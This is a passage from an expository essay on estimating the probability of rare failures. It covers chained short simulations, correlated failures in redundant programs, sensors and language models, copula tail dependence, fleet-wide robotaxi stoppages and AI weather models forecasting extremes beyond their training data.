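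Their test system is a row of n states in which each step leads to a neighbour or nowhere. The chain spends most of its time near three favoured places, at the two ends and in the middle, with two unpopular stretches in between. In the long run, it visits state i with a probability p(i) proportional to

exp[((n − 1)/4π) cos(4π(i − 1)/(n − 1))].

Adding states makes the favoured places more dominant, and the average time to escape from the middle grows exponentially with the number of states. The probability of reaching the far end, starting right beside the near end, shrinks exponentially, from about 0.8% with 20 states to about three in ten million with 80.

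Yet no individual step becomes rare. The chance of moving from i to a neighbour j is p(j)/(2(p(i) + p(j))), and the formula for p keeps the ratio of p between neighbours below e, about 2.7, however long the row is. Every step to a neighbour therefore has a probability of at least 1/(2(1 + e)), or about 13%. The chain rarely crosses an unpopular stretch because it must take many steps in the less likely direction, each of which is common enough to measure.

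In this system, the committor depends only on one ratio per state, the odds of stepping down rather than up. With 80 states, Cheng and Weare used 10n³, or 5.12 million, observed steps, spread evenly over the 78 states between the ends. This gives about 65,000 steps per state, enough to estimate each ratio to within about 1.2%. An error in one ratio changes the committor by at most the same percentage, and the 78 errors combine, as the square root of the sum of their squares, to at most about 11%. Direct sampling from the state beside the near end would need roughly 300 million complete runs for the same accuracy, and would estimate the committor for that state only.

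Cheng and Weare's general result covers systems with many more connections. For a large number M of short runs, they prove that

M × (relative error)² ≤ Σ S(k, l)/(μ(k) Q(k, l)²), summed over all pairs of different states k and l.

Here S(k, l) is the probability that a run from k is in l after one lag, and μ(k) is the share of runs that start in k. Q(k, l) is the probability of getting from k to l by any route before returning to k or reaching some other end point. This bound is for the committor, and the bound for estimates of waiting times is slightly larger. A bad estimate of the probability of jumping from k to l has little effect on the result if the system can easily reach l some other way, because Q(k, l) is then large.

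Three conditions keep this sum small. Each state must receive at least a share α/n of the starting points. The transitions with probability above some fixed level c must connect all the states. A direct jump between states that are d such transitions apart must have probability at most C exp(−βd²).

The states k and l are connected by d steps, each with probability at least c, so Q is at least c^d. The ratio S/Q² is therefore at most C exp(−βd² − 2d ln c), which is at most C exp((ln c)²/β) for every d. There are about n² pairs of states, and 1/μ(k) is at most n/α, so multiplying these gives a bound proportional to n³. If the number of states doubles, keeping the same relative accuracy takes at most about eight times as many runs, even if the event becomes thousands of times rarer.

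This explains how a model of ordinary steps can yield the probability of an extreme outcome. But n is the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. A traffic scene described by 20 numbers, each divided into ten ranges, has 10²⁰ states, and a bound that grows with the cube of n is useless at that size. The theorem also assumes that the states are given and leaves out the error from grouping different situations into one state. In practice, analysts keep n small by leaving variables out, as Finkel and colleagues did when they reduced the atmosphere to five days of one wind speed.

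### What can break the chain

Chaining relies on four assumptions, each of which fails in some realistic case. The description of a state must include everything that matters for the next step, every link in the chain must appear in the data, no single link may be rare, and the rules must stay the same.

Leaving a variable out of the description of a state can greatly change the forecast. *Learning forecasts of rare stratospheric transitions from short simulations* (Finkel, Webber and colleagues, 2021) studied a simplified model of the polar winds with 75 variables. Based only on wind speed at an altitude of 30 kilometres, a state with a wind of about 38 metres a second had an even chance of leading to a breakdown. But two states with that same wind had committors of 0.31 and 0.73 when the researchers also considered how much heat atmospheric waves were carrying towards the pole. They then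 ran 100 simulations from each state, of which 28 and 68 respectively ended in a breakdown.

Such an omission does more harm over many steps, because the same hidden condition can affect all of them. In the example of the six escalations, fog might cover one journey in ten, with each escalation following the last with probability 0.5 in fog and 1/18 in clear weather. The average over all journeys would still be 0.1 per link. An analyst who measures each link on an ordinary mix of journeys and doesn't record fog will therefore calculate a crash probability of one in a million, when the true probability is about 0.1 × 0.5⁶, or one in 640. Trials that start from situations the earlier escalations actually produced would avoid this mistake, because nearly all the trials of later links would be in fog.

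Researchers can test whether the state description is missing information by computing the committor at several lags. Weare and Dinner explain that the committor should be the same at every lag if the present state contains everything that matters. If it varies, researchers can lengthen the lag until the committor stops changing, add past observations to the description, or correct the equations for memory. The memory correction cut the necessary lag by about a factor of ten in tests on a simple model system and on the small helix. None of these remedies can reveal a condition that lasts longer than the recorded runs, such as a fault that a car has for months.

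A description that is good enough for moderate events may also fail for extreme ones. In their later study, Finkel and colleagues looked at which variables best predict how soon a breakdown will come. Today's wind was the most useful under the standard definition of a breakdown, but the winds of the preceding four days mattered more for more severe breakdowns. An analyst who chose a description because it worked for ordinary breakdowns might have left out those earlier winds.

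Missing links are the most common problem with data that was recorded rather than collected by design. Cheng and Weare repeated their experiment with the same transition probabilities, but drew the starting states in proportion to how often the chain visits them, much as a long recording would. The errors then grew exponentially with the number of states. With 80 states, the least visited received on average only one or two of the 5.12 million starting points, and the equations usually had no usable solution.

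Evenly spaced starting points are easy to choose along a row of 80 states, but not among the possible arrangements of a protein or a busy junction. *Nonparametric Reaction Coordinate Optimization with Histories* (2025) notes that covering the relevant states is particularly difficult for rare events in systems with many variables. Finkel and colleagues (2021) had an advantage that most analysts lack, because they could take their starting points from a 500,000-day simulation that had already passed through many breakdowns. They chose more of these points from the rarely visited regions. They also used 500,000 short runs of 20 days each, which is 20 times as much simulated time as the long simulation. They say this was more than they needed, and they got a reasonable committor from a tenth as many runs, though that is still twice the simulated time of the long simulation. They acknowledge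 that such a long simulation would be impractical for a more complex model, and that researchers would need another way to find the starting points.

Chaining helps less when one link is almost as rare as the event itself, even if every link is in the data. Suppose a crash needs only an ordinary distraction, with probability 0.1, and a burst tyre, with probability one in 100,000. The product is again one in a million, but estimating the second link to within 10% takes about 10 million trials, only ten times fewer than estimating the crash directly. If the tyre loses pressure gradually, we can divide that link into more likely steps and need far fewer trials. If the tyre hits a piece of metal on the road, there may be no intermediate stages to measure.

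The choice of lag can create the same difficulty. Cheng and Weare slowed their chain by making each step to a neighbour five times less likely. With 40 states, a lag of one step was too short because most runs ended where they had started. The error was smallest at a lag of about 30. With a very long lag, each run continues to an end point, so the whole event becomes a single link. This is direct sampling again, and the condition that common transitions connect all the states no longer holds.

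The last premise is that the future follows the same rules as the data. Most of this research adopts it openly. *Routes to rare events with optimally timed perturbations* (2026), for example, sets out to estimate probabilities for a fixed model and parameters, and so for an unchanging climate. The simplified model of the polar winds shows how much can depend on this premise. Its equations include small random pushes to the wind, of about one metre a second per day. When Finkel and colleagues reduced them to below 0.8, breakdowns became far less frequent, and when they raised them above 1.5, the wind no longer had separate strong and weak states. Yet the wind in this model ranges from about −30 to 70 metres a second, so changing the daily pushes by a few tenths would hardly affect a short forecast.

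Even when a system's rules stay the same, chained predictions can be inaccurate if the one-step model gets those rules slightly wrong. *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026) reports multi-decade runs of two learned weather models. The researchers pooled several runs to estimate return periods longer than 45 years. Pooling assumes an unchanging climate, which they consider valid for wind. At long return periods, ArchesWeather and a conventional climate model both produced winds that were clearly too weak, while ArchesWeatherGen stayed closer to the reanalysis.

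A software update can suddenly change how a self-driving car brakes, yields and changes lanes, and other drivers may then respond to it differently. The millions of transitions recorded before the update describe the old behaviour, so the developer has to show which of them still apply before using them in a new chain.

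## Combining models of separate parts

A car can also crash because several parts fail at once, for example when its camera and radar both miss a pedestrian. Engineers calculate the probability of such accidents with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the component failures that could cause it.

Fault trees have two basic kinds of junction. At an OR junction, any one of the failures below is enough to cause the one above, so its probability is at most the sum of theirs. At an AND junction, all of them must happen, and engineers multiply their probabilities. If a car hits a pedestrian when its brakes fail, or when its camera and radar both miss the pedestrian, the probability is about

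P(brakes fail) + P(camera misses) × P(radar misses).

Adding two sensors' failure rates never underestimates the chance that at least one fails, even when the failures are related. Multiplying the rates gives the chance that both fail only if the failures are independent. Otherwise, that chance could be anywhere between zero and the failure rate of the better sensor.

### The price of a shared cause

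Suppose two channels each fail once in 10,000 uses. If they fail independently, they fail together once in 100 million uses. By the counting formula, measuring one channel's failure rate to within 10% takes about a million uses, while measuring the joint rate directly would take 10 billion.

Now suppose 1% of each channel's failures have a shared cause that always disables both. That cause alone makes them fail together about once in a million uses, a hundred times as often as independence predicts. If it also disables a third channel, adding that channel lowers the independent part of the risk to one in a trillion, but all three still fail together once in a million uses.

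The test that measures each channel's failure rate well would give little evidence of the shared cause. In a million uses of both channels, each fails about a hundred times, but they fail together only once on average. The chance that the test contains no joint failure is more than one in three.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers hoped that if separate teams each wrote their own version of a program, the versions would fail independently. The versions run side by side, and the system follows the majority. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on the wings of its A310.

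Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To enter the experiment, it had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

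Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests, and under independence the chance of this happening even once in the whole experiment would be less than one in a trillion. One Irvine program failed on 97 tests, and one Virginia program failed on 94 of those tests.

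Some of these coincidences happened because students had the same gaps in their knowledge of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

A second program still reduced failures about 54-fold, although independent failures would have given a reduction of about 1,900-fold. According to the published counts, an average program failed about 700 times in the million tests, while two programs picked at random failed together about 13 times. About 2% of an average program's failures therefore coincided with a failure of any given other program, not far from the 1% in the example above.

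Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one problem, that the programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and that most of the students had little professional experience. They say that using several versions may still be worthwhile, but that engineers should not calculate the benefit as if the versions failed independently.

Separate work doesn't guarantee separate failures because some inputs are harder than others. Write θ(x) for the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written without any contact both fail on that input with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

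P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs each cause one program in ten to fail, and the rest cause no failures. An average program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two programs fail together once in 10,000 inputs, whereas they would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent.

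### Learned models make the same mistakes

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one benchmark, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those.

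*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how shared errors affect majority voting. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6%. If their errors were independent, all 15 would be wrong on about six questions in a million, assuming the best model was 90.5% accurate and the other 14 were each wrong half the time.

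For safety, how often models fail together matters more than whether they choose the same wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic were all wrong on six of 46 difficult science questions. The sample is small, and flaws in the questions could explain some of the shared errors.

Image classifiers are closer to the driving problem. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of simple neural networks to recognise letters or everyday objects in small images. They measured the correlation between the networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks fail on exactly the same images. The correlation was 0.71–0.74 for networks trained on the same images and 0.57–0.66 for networks trained on separate halves of the data. Using a different network design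 made almost no difference. On the images where the networks were most confident, the correlation was close to 1, so when one network made a confident mistake, the other was almost always wrong too.

### Dependence in the tail

The examples so far treat failure as a yes-or-no event. Measured quantities, such as the errors a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner) make in judging distance, can depend on each other differently at extreme values than at ordinary ones.

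A copula joins models of single quantities into a model of how they vary together. For two quantities, the Gaussian copula replaces each value with the score at the same percentile of a standard bell curve, then assumes that the two scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. An analyst can model each sensor's error perfectly, including its tail, and still get the sensors' joint extremes wrong by choosing the wrong copula.

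Tail dependence measures how strongly extremes coincide. Give each quantity a threshold that it exceeds with probability q. The coefficient of tail dependence is the limit, as q goes to zero, of

P(both exceed their thresholds)/q,

which is the chance that one quantity is extreme given that the other is equally extreme.

With the Gaussian copula, this limit is zero for every correlation below one. Let x be the bell-curve score that each quantity exceeds with probability q. If both scores exceed x, their sum exceeds 2x. The sum also follows a bell curve, with variance 2(1 + ρ), so

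P(both exceed x) ≤ P(Z > x√(2/(1 + ρ))),

where Z is a standard bell-curve variable. The square root is greater than 1 whenever ρ is below 1, so the bound lies further out in the tail than x itself. A bell curve thins out so fast that the bound, divided by q, shrinks to zero as x grows.

The Gumbel copula (distinct from the Gumbel distribution) keeps its dependence in the upper tail. With a parameter of 1.5, the probability of a joint exceedance is 2q − 1 + (1 − q)^1.587, and the coefficient of tail dependence is 0.41. Its rank correlation is then the same as that of a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5. Under either copula, the journey with the larger camera error in a pair also has the larger lidar error two times out of three.

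| Each error exceeds its threshold | Both, if independent | Both, Gaussian copula | Both, Gumbel copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| once in 100 journeys | once in 10,000 | once in 770 | once in 240 |
| once in 10,000 journeys | once in 100 million | once in 430,000 | once in 24,000 |

The probabilities of joint exceedance under the two copulas differ by a factor of about three at the first threshold and eighteen at the second. In a thousand journeys, we should expect one or two joint exceedances of the first threshold under the Gaussian copula and four under the Gumbel. This difference is too small to tell the copulas apart reliably, so we can't use the data to choose which one to extend to the second threshold.

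Before 2008, banks used the Gaussian copula to price collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, which divide the income from a pool of debts into slices. The safest slices lose money only if many borrowers default together, so their value depends on the joint tail. Marginal Revolution's *The Gaussian copula and financial risk correlation* (2009) quotes Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, as saying that the market for corporate CDOs relied "almost exclusively" on this model. Banks and rating agencies also used it for CDOs built from mortgage securities, and *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) discusses its drawbacks in an account of the subprime crisis. The copula was only part of the problem, because many estimates of the risk of individual mortgages were also too optimistic, and a better copula would not have corrected them.

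### Can separate sensors replace a billion hours of testing?

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, make an influential case for multiplying together the failure rates of a driving system's separate parts. They aim for at most one dangerous sensing error per billion hours. Testing the whole system to that standard would take more than a billion hours, which they compare to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

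One proposal uses three subsystems based on different technologies, with the car following the majority. Any two subsystems must fail together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p per hour, both subsystems in a given pair do so with probability at most cp². There are three pairs, and the same bound applies to false alarms, which can also cause accidents through sudden braking, so the total is at most 6cp². With c = 1, each subsystem can fail about once in 77,000 hours and the car still meets a target of about one error per billion hours. The proposal therefore requires around 100,000 hours of testing per subsystem instead of a billion.

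Mobileye later settled on two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Each builds its own complete model of the car's surroundings, and Mobileye has tested each in its own fleet. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* claims that this design reduces the data needed for validation from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. A large reduction would be especially useful because developers must repeat much of the validation after software updates.

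The calculation works only if c stays small as the subsystems improve, but c grows if a fixed share of failures has a common cause. With a 1% share, c is about 0.01/p. If each subsystem fails once in 77,000 hours, c is nearly 800, and the bound on dangerous errors is nearly 800 times the target. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives a less demanding example, in which two subsystems that each fail once in 10,000 hours must together fail at most once in 10 million. Even there, the subsystems can share no more than about one failure in a thousand.

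Gottschalk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using the correlation ρ between two subsystems' errors. If each subsystem fails with a small probability p, the probability that both fail is about ρp + p². Once p is much smaller than ρ, the first term dominates, so with a correlation of just 0.01, adding the second subsystem reduces the failure probability by at most a factor of 100. In their most favourable scenario, testing a car's vision directly takes 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 would raise it to about 37 billion.

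Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue on physical grounds that errors in different sensors are approximately independent. Bad weather affects cameras but has little effect on radar, while irrelevant metal objects can cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the camera tends to miss real objects while the lidar detects objects that aren't there, and the calculation treats these as separate kinds of error. They add that in heavy fog the affected sensor would make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop would not be dangerous.

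These are good reasons to expect lower correlations than Gottschalk and colleagues measured, since their networks all processed the same kind of simple image. When they gave networks different views of three-dimensional digits, the correlation fell, but not enough to get the full saving. However, the physical differences apply only to the sensors. The subsystems can still fail together if their software learned from examples with the same labelling mistakes, or if both rely on the same outdated map.

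Measuring the correlation between two subsystems' failures precisely enough to show independence takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. With N samples, the estimated correlation has a typical error of about 1/√N. If each subsystem fails with probability p, the correlation must be about as small as p to get the full benefit of having two, so N must be at least around 1/p². Testing the whole system takes a similar number of samples, because the joint failure rate under independence is p². Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, made the same objection to separately written programs. They also argued that informal arguments for independence are too weak to replace measurement.

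A developer can try to get around this by testing both subsystems together in fog, glare and other conditions likely to affect both. Such tests can find shared causes of failure that someone has already thought of. But suppose an unforeseen condition occurs once in a million hours and always makes both subsystems fail. A test of 100,000 hours has a 90% chance of missing it, yet it causes a thousand times as many failures as the target allows. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that there may be many such conditions, each too rare to appear in the test data but collectively common.

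With two subsystems instead of three, there is no majority when they disagree. If the car brakes whenever either one detects a danger, it misses only the dangers that both miss, but it reacts to the false alarms of both. The calculation also leaves out bad decisions based on correct perception, which Mobileye treats as a separate kind of failure.

Mobileye has a strong case that a second sensing system makes a car safer. Even Knight and Leveson's programs improved about fiftyfold in pairs, despite their shared mistakes. The case for measuring the improvement by testing each system separately is much weaker, because the improvement depends on how often both systems fail together, which separate tests don't measure.

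### Failures of a whole fleet

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street and blocked traffic.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the outage caused a sudden rise in these requests, and the backlog delayed some replies. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo then told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. Waymo later began a software update that gives cars more information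 about regional power cuts.

A test of one car at one dark light would probably have gone well, because the car would have asked for help and quickly received it. The delays appear only when many cars ask at once. Suppose remote workers can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If an outage raises this to 120, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting and a new one takes 12 minutes to reach a worker. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the same event created the need for help and made it harder to get. Stanford CIS points out that some stalled taxis were blocking others, which makes it hard for remote workers to handle each car separately.

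A similar stoppage affected driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Traffic police began receiving reports of stationary cars at about 8:57 p.m., according to Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary cause and reported no injuries. An officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

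No realistic rate of independent breakdowns could produce this. If 500 cars each had a 1% chance of breaking down on a given evening, five would break down on average, and the probability of 100 or more breaking down would be less than one in 10⁹⁰. Anyone who estimated the risk of a mass stoppage from the breakdown rate of single cars would have concluded that one was impossible.

Apollo Go partly resumed service in Wuhan in August without having published why its cars had stopped, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), blames a lost connection to the company's cloud servers, which made each car stop where it was to minimise risk. If this unofficial explanation is right, the cars did what their designers intended. Stopping may be sensible for one car, but it is dangerous when a hundred cars do it at once on busy main roads.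 The commentary also describes a draft national standard that would require cars to cope with a lost connection on their own. That would remove one shared cause, but cars with the same software would still tend to respond to other problems in the same way.

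## What a model knows outside its training data

A learned model's domain of validity is the set of situations in which its output is accurate enough for its purpose. Developers know what the training data contains, but this domain can have different boundaries from the data. A model can fail on situations that resemble its data and succeed on some that look quite unlike it.

### Where the data ends

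Under the simplest definition, a new situation is outside the training data if any variable is above its highest or below its lowest value in that data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. A tighter boundary is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses every training point. It also excludes unusual combinations of ordinary values. If the training data includes a car driving at 80 miles an hour on dry roads and at 15 on ice, then driving at 80 on ice is within the ranges of speed and road surface but outside the hull.

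Both definitions exclude too much when there are many variables. Suppose a model has 1,000 independent inputs and 1,000 training examples. A new example from the same source has a 2/1,001 chance of setting a new high or low on any given input, so it stays within all 1,000 ranges only about 13.5% of the time. In the 2020 weather data that Zhang and colleagues used, each twice-daily snapshot has an average of about 220 grid cells with record heat for the month. Both definitions put these snapshots outside the data, yet AI models forecast most of this weather well.

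In a talk about their study, Zhang and colleagues showed several neural networks fitted to data between −2 and 2. All matched the data almost perfectly, but their curves behaved arbitrarily outside that range. A model works outside its training data only if the relationships it has learned still hold there.

Local learned models may stay accurate outside their training data when a familiar mechanism is stronger than before, as when a car ahead brakes harder than any in the record. They may also do so when a familiar mechanism appears in a new place, such as a city absent from the data where drivers cut in the same way. If the mechanism is new, such as a dam burst on a river whose recorded floods all came from snowmelt, the training data contains nothing relevant to learn from.

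### A weather model without strong storms

Climate researchers call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but stronger or rarer than any on record. Few real gray swans are available to test a model on. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial ones by removing strong tropical cyclones from a model's training data and then testing its forecasts of such storms.

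Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, a neural network from Nvidia that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and chains these steps into longer forecasts. The training data came from the ERA5 reanalysis and covered 1979–2015. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre, so they deleted every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly removes storms of Category 3 and above. That was about a quarter of some 54,000 snapshots.

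A model trained without strong storms might do worse simply because it had less data, so the researchers made another training set of the same size by deleting random snapshots that contained no strong storms. Two further sets lacked strong storms only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic, and a fifth was complete. They trained five models on each set from different random starting values, making 25 in total. Each model took about a week to train on four specialised processors. Adjusting an existing model would have taken less computation, but that model would already have learned from the deleted storms.

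The test used 20 storms from 2018–2023 that reached Category 5, which Sun and colleagues defined as a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. ERA5 underestimates the strength of strong cyclones, so its categories only approximate the official ones. Each training set had five models, and each model forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 5,100 forecasts per training set from each stage of the storms' development.

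The models trained on complete or randomly reduced data forecast the storms' growth fairly well, but tended to make the storms too weak. In the models trained without strong storms, a cyclone strengthened for about a day, then almost stopped strengthening as its pressure neared 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If the forecast began when the storm was already strong, these models predicted that it would weaken. A few of their forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to fail.

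In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles an hour within 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on strong storms reached Category 5, about a day later than the storm did. Every forecast from models trained without strong storms kept Lee's central pressure above 980 hPa for the full five days, which meant predicting only a moderate storm.

Neither ordinary tests nor the forecasts themselves revealed this problem. The models trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms. A weather service that chose between these models by their usual scores would have had no reason to reject the dangerous ones.

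### Similar numbers and similar storms

The reduced training data still included many pressures below 988 hPa, because winter storms outside the tropics often reach them, but these did not help the model with tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two kinds of storm work. Heat released by condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. Storms at higher latitudes draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, and very low pressure there often comes with quite light winds. The model had therefore seen low enough pressures, but with a different relationship between pressure and wind.

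Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. Models whose training data lacked strong storms in only one basin predicted that every Category 5 storm tested in that basin would strengthen, and many of the predicted pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, these models did about as well as the models trained on complete data. They were less accurate overall, perhaps because their training data had fewer strong storms. The transfer surprised Sun and colleagues because the inputs implicitly encode location, so the model could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

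They also tested whether the forecasts obeyed a basic law of cyclones, gradient-wind balance:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Z is the height of a surface of constant air pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed around it, g is the acceleration of gravity, and f is a term for the Earth's rotation. The slope of the pressure surface must provide the force that keeps the air moving in a circle. At 20 degrees latitude and 50 kilometres from the centre, a wind of 30 metres a second requires the surface to rise by about 2.0 metres per kilometre. A wind of 60 metres a second requires a rise of about 7.6 metres per kilometre, nearly four times as much.

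Cyclones in ERA5 obey this balance, but the forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The violations were similar in size whether the models were trained on complete data or on data without strong storms. They therefore can't explain why only one group missed the Category 5 storms, and checking for them would not have identified the bad forecasts.

The experiment tested one model on one kind of event. The jump it tested was large, from Category 2 to Category 5, so a model might still predict an event slightly stronger than those it was trained on. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because they learn in much the same way. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, a 2026 paper on simulated storms, still calls it an open question whether data-driven models can produce events more extreme than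 any in their training data.

### The rain in Dubai

*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports that Dubai Airport received 144 millimetres of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines how three AI models forecast the storm. In ERA5, average rainfall over a 100-by-100-kilometre square around the city reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 millimetres in the training data.

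Google DeepMind's GraphCast and the European weather centre's AIFS both forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. GraphCast forecast over 40 millimetres even eight days ahead. A third model, FuXi, got the timing and location right but forecast only about 25 millimetres five days ahead.

The wind and the humidity each had precedents in the area, but together they carried more moisture northwards there than at any time in the training data. But the data did include many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models succeeded through "translocation", which means learning from similar events in other regions.

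The evidence for this is less direct than in the cyclone experiment, because retraining GraphCast or AIFS without those other storms would have cost too much. Instead, Sun and colleagues measured which parts of the world affect each model's six-hour forecast for Dubai, and found that they extend far beyond the region. They acknowledge that this does not prove that the models learned from distant storms. They report that further training on modified data also pointed to translocation, and they found no evidence that the models had extrapolated the heavier rain from weaker local storms.

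GraphCast underestimated the world's heaviest rain even when its training data included heavier examples. Sun and colleagues tested it on five storms from 2020–2023 that brought 90–100 millimetres in 12 hours. The training data included a similar type of storm with 126 millimetres, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30–60. One reason is that neural networks tend to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, which smooths out intense local rain. This smoothing builds up over longer forecasts. FuXi's one-day forecast for Dubai, which had less of it, reached 44 millimetres, well above the local training maximum. An underestimated extreme therefore does not always mean that the model has reached the limits of its training data.

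### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested three AI models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, on a much larger set of events. They defined records much as Wessel and colleagues did, and found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind on land outside Antarctica in 2020. They compared the models with HRES, the European centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

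The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The gap was largest for forecasts of a few days. Results for 2018 were similar. The AI models also tended to miss the same records as one another, possibly because they had learned from the same data.

The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their strength. These errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as though the forecasts had a soft upper limit near the highest value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the models cannot extrapolate reliably beyond their training data.

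Errors can grow like this even without such a limit. Suppose forecast and real temperatures follow bell curves with the same spread and a correlation of 0.95. Moving every forecast 5% closer to normal minimises the average squared error. On days that turn out 10 degrees hotter than normal, the original forecast is too low by 0.5 degrees on average and the adjusted one by about 1 degree. On days 20 degrees hotter than normal, both errors double. Wessel and colleagues attribute at least some of the AI models' reported weakness to this pull towards the mean.

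Another test by Zhang and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by varying amounts and compared the share of records it caught with its rate of false alarms. Moving forecasts closer to normal doesn't change which days at a given place have the hottest forecasts, so it should have little effect on this comparison, but HRES still did better. However, Wessel and colleagues cite recent studies in which statistically corrected AI forecasts contained more information about extremes than physics-based ones.

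In Wessel and colleagues' comparison, newer AI models that produce many possible forecasts mostly did better than a physics-based set of forecasts, but the size and even the direction of the advantage depended on the reference data. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat and the European centre's operational analysis contains 795,818, with only 317,268 in both. The AI models clearly did better against the operational analysis, but results against ERA5 were mixed. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where 50–52% of records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based set.

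Success on such records is also consistent with the cyclone experiment. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out that an event can be unprecedented in one location but have precedents elsewhere in a global model's training data. A July afternoon that sets a heat record in London may be ordinary in Seville, so a model can forecast it using what it learned from heat in other places. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out failure beyond the training distribution, and suggest retraining models without certain extremes to test for this.

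### Do equations reach further than data?

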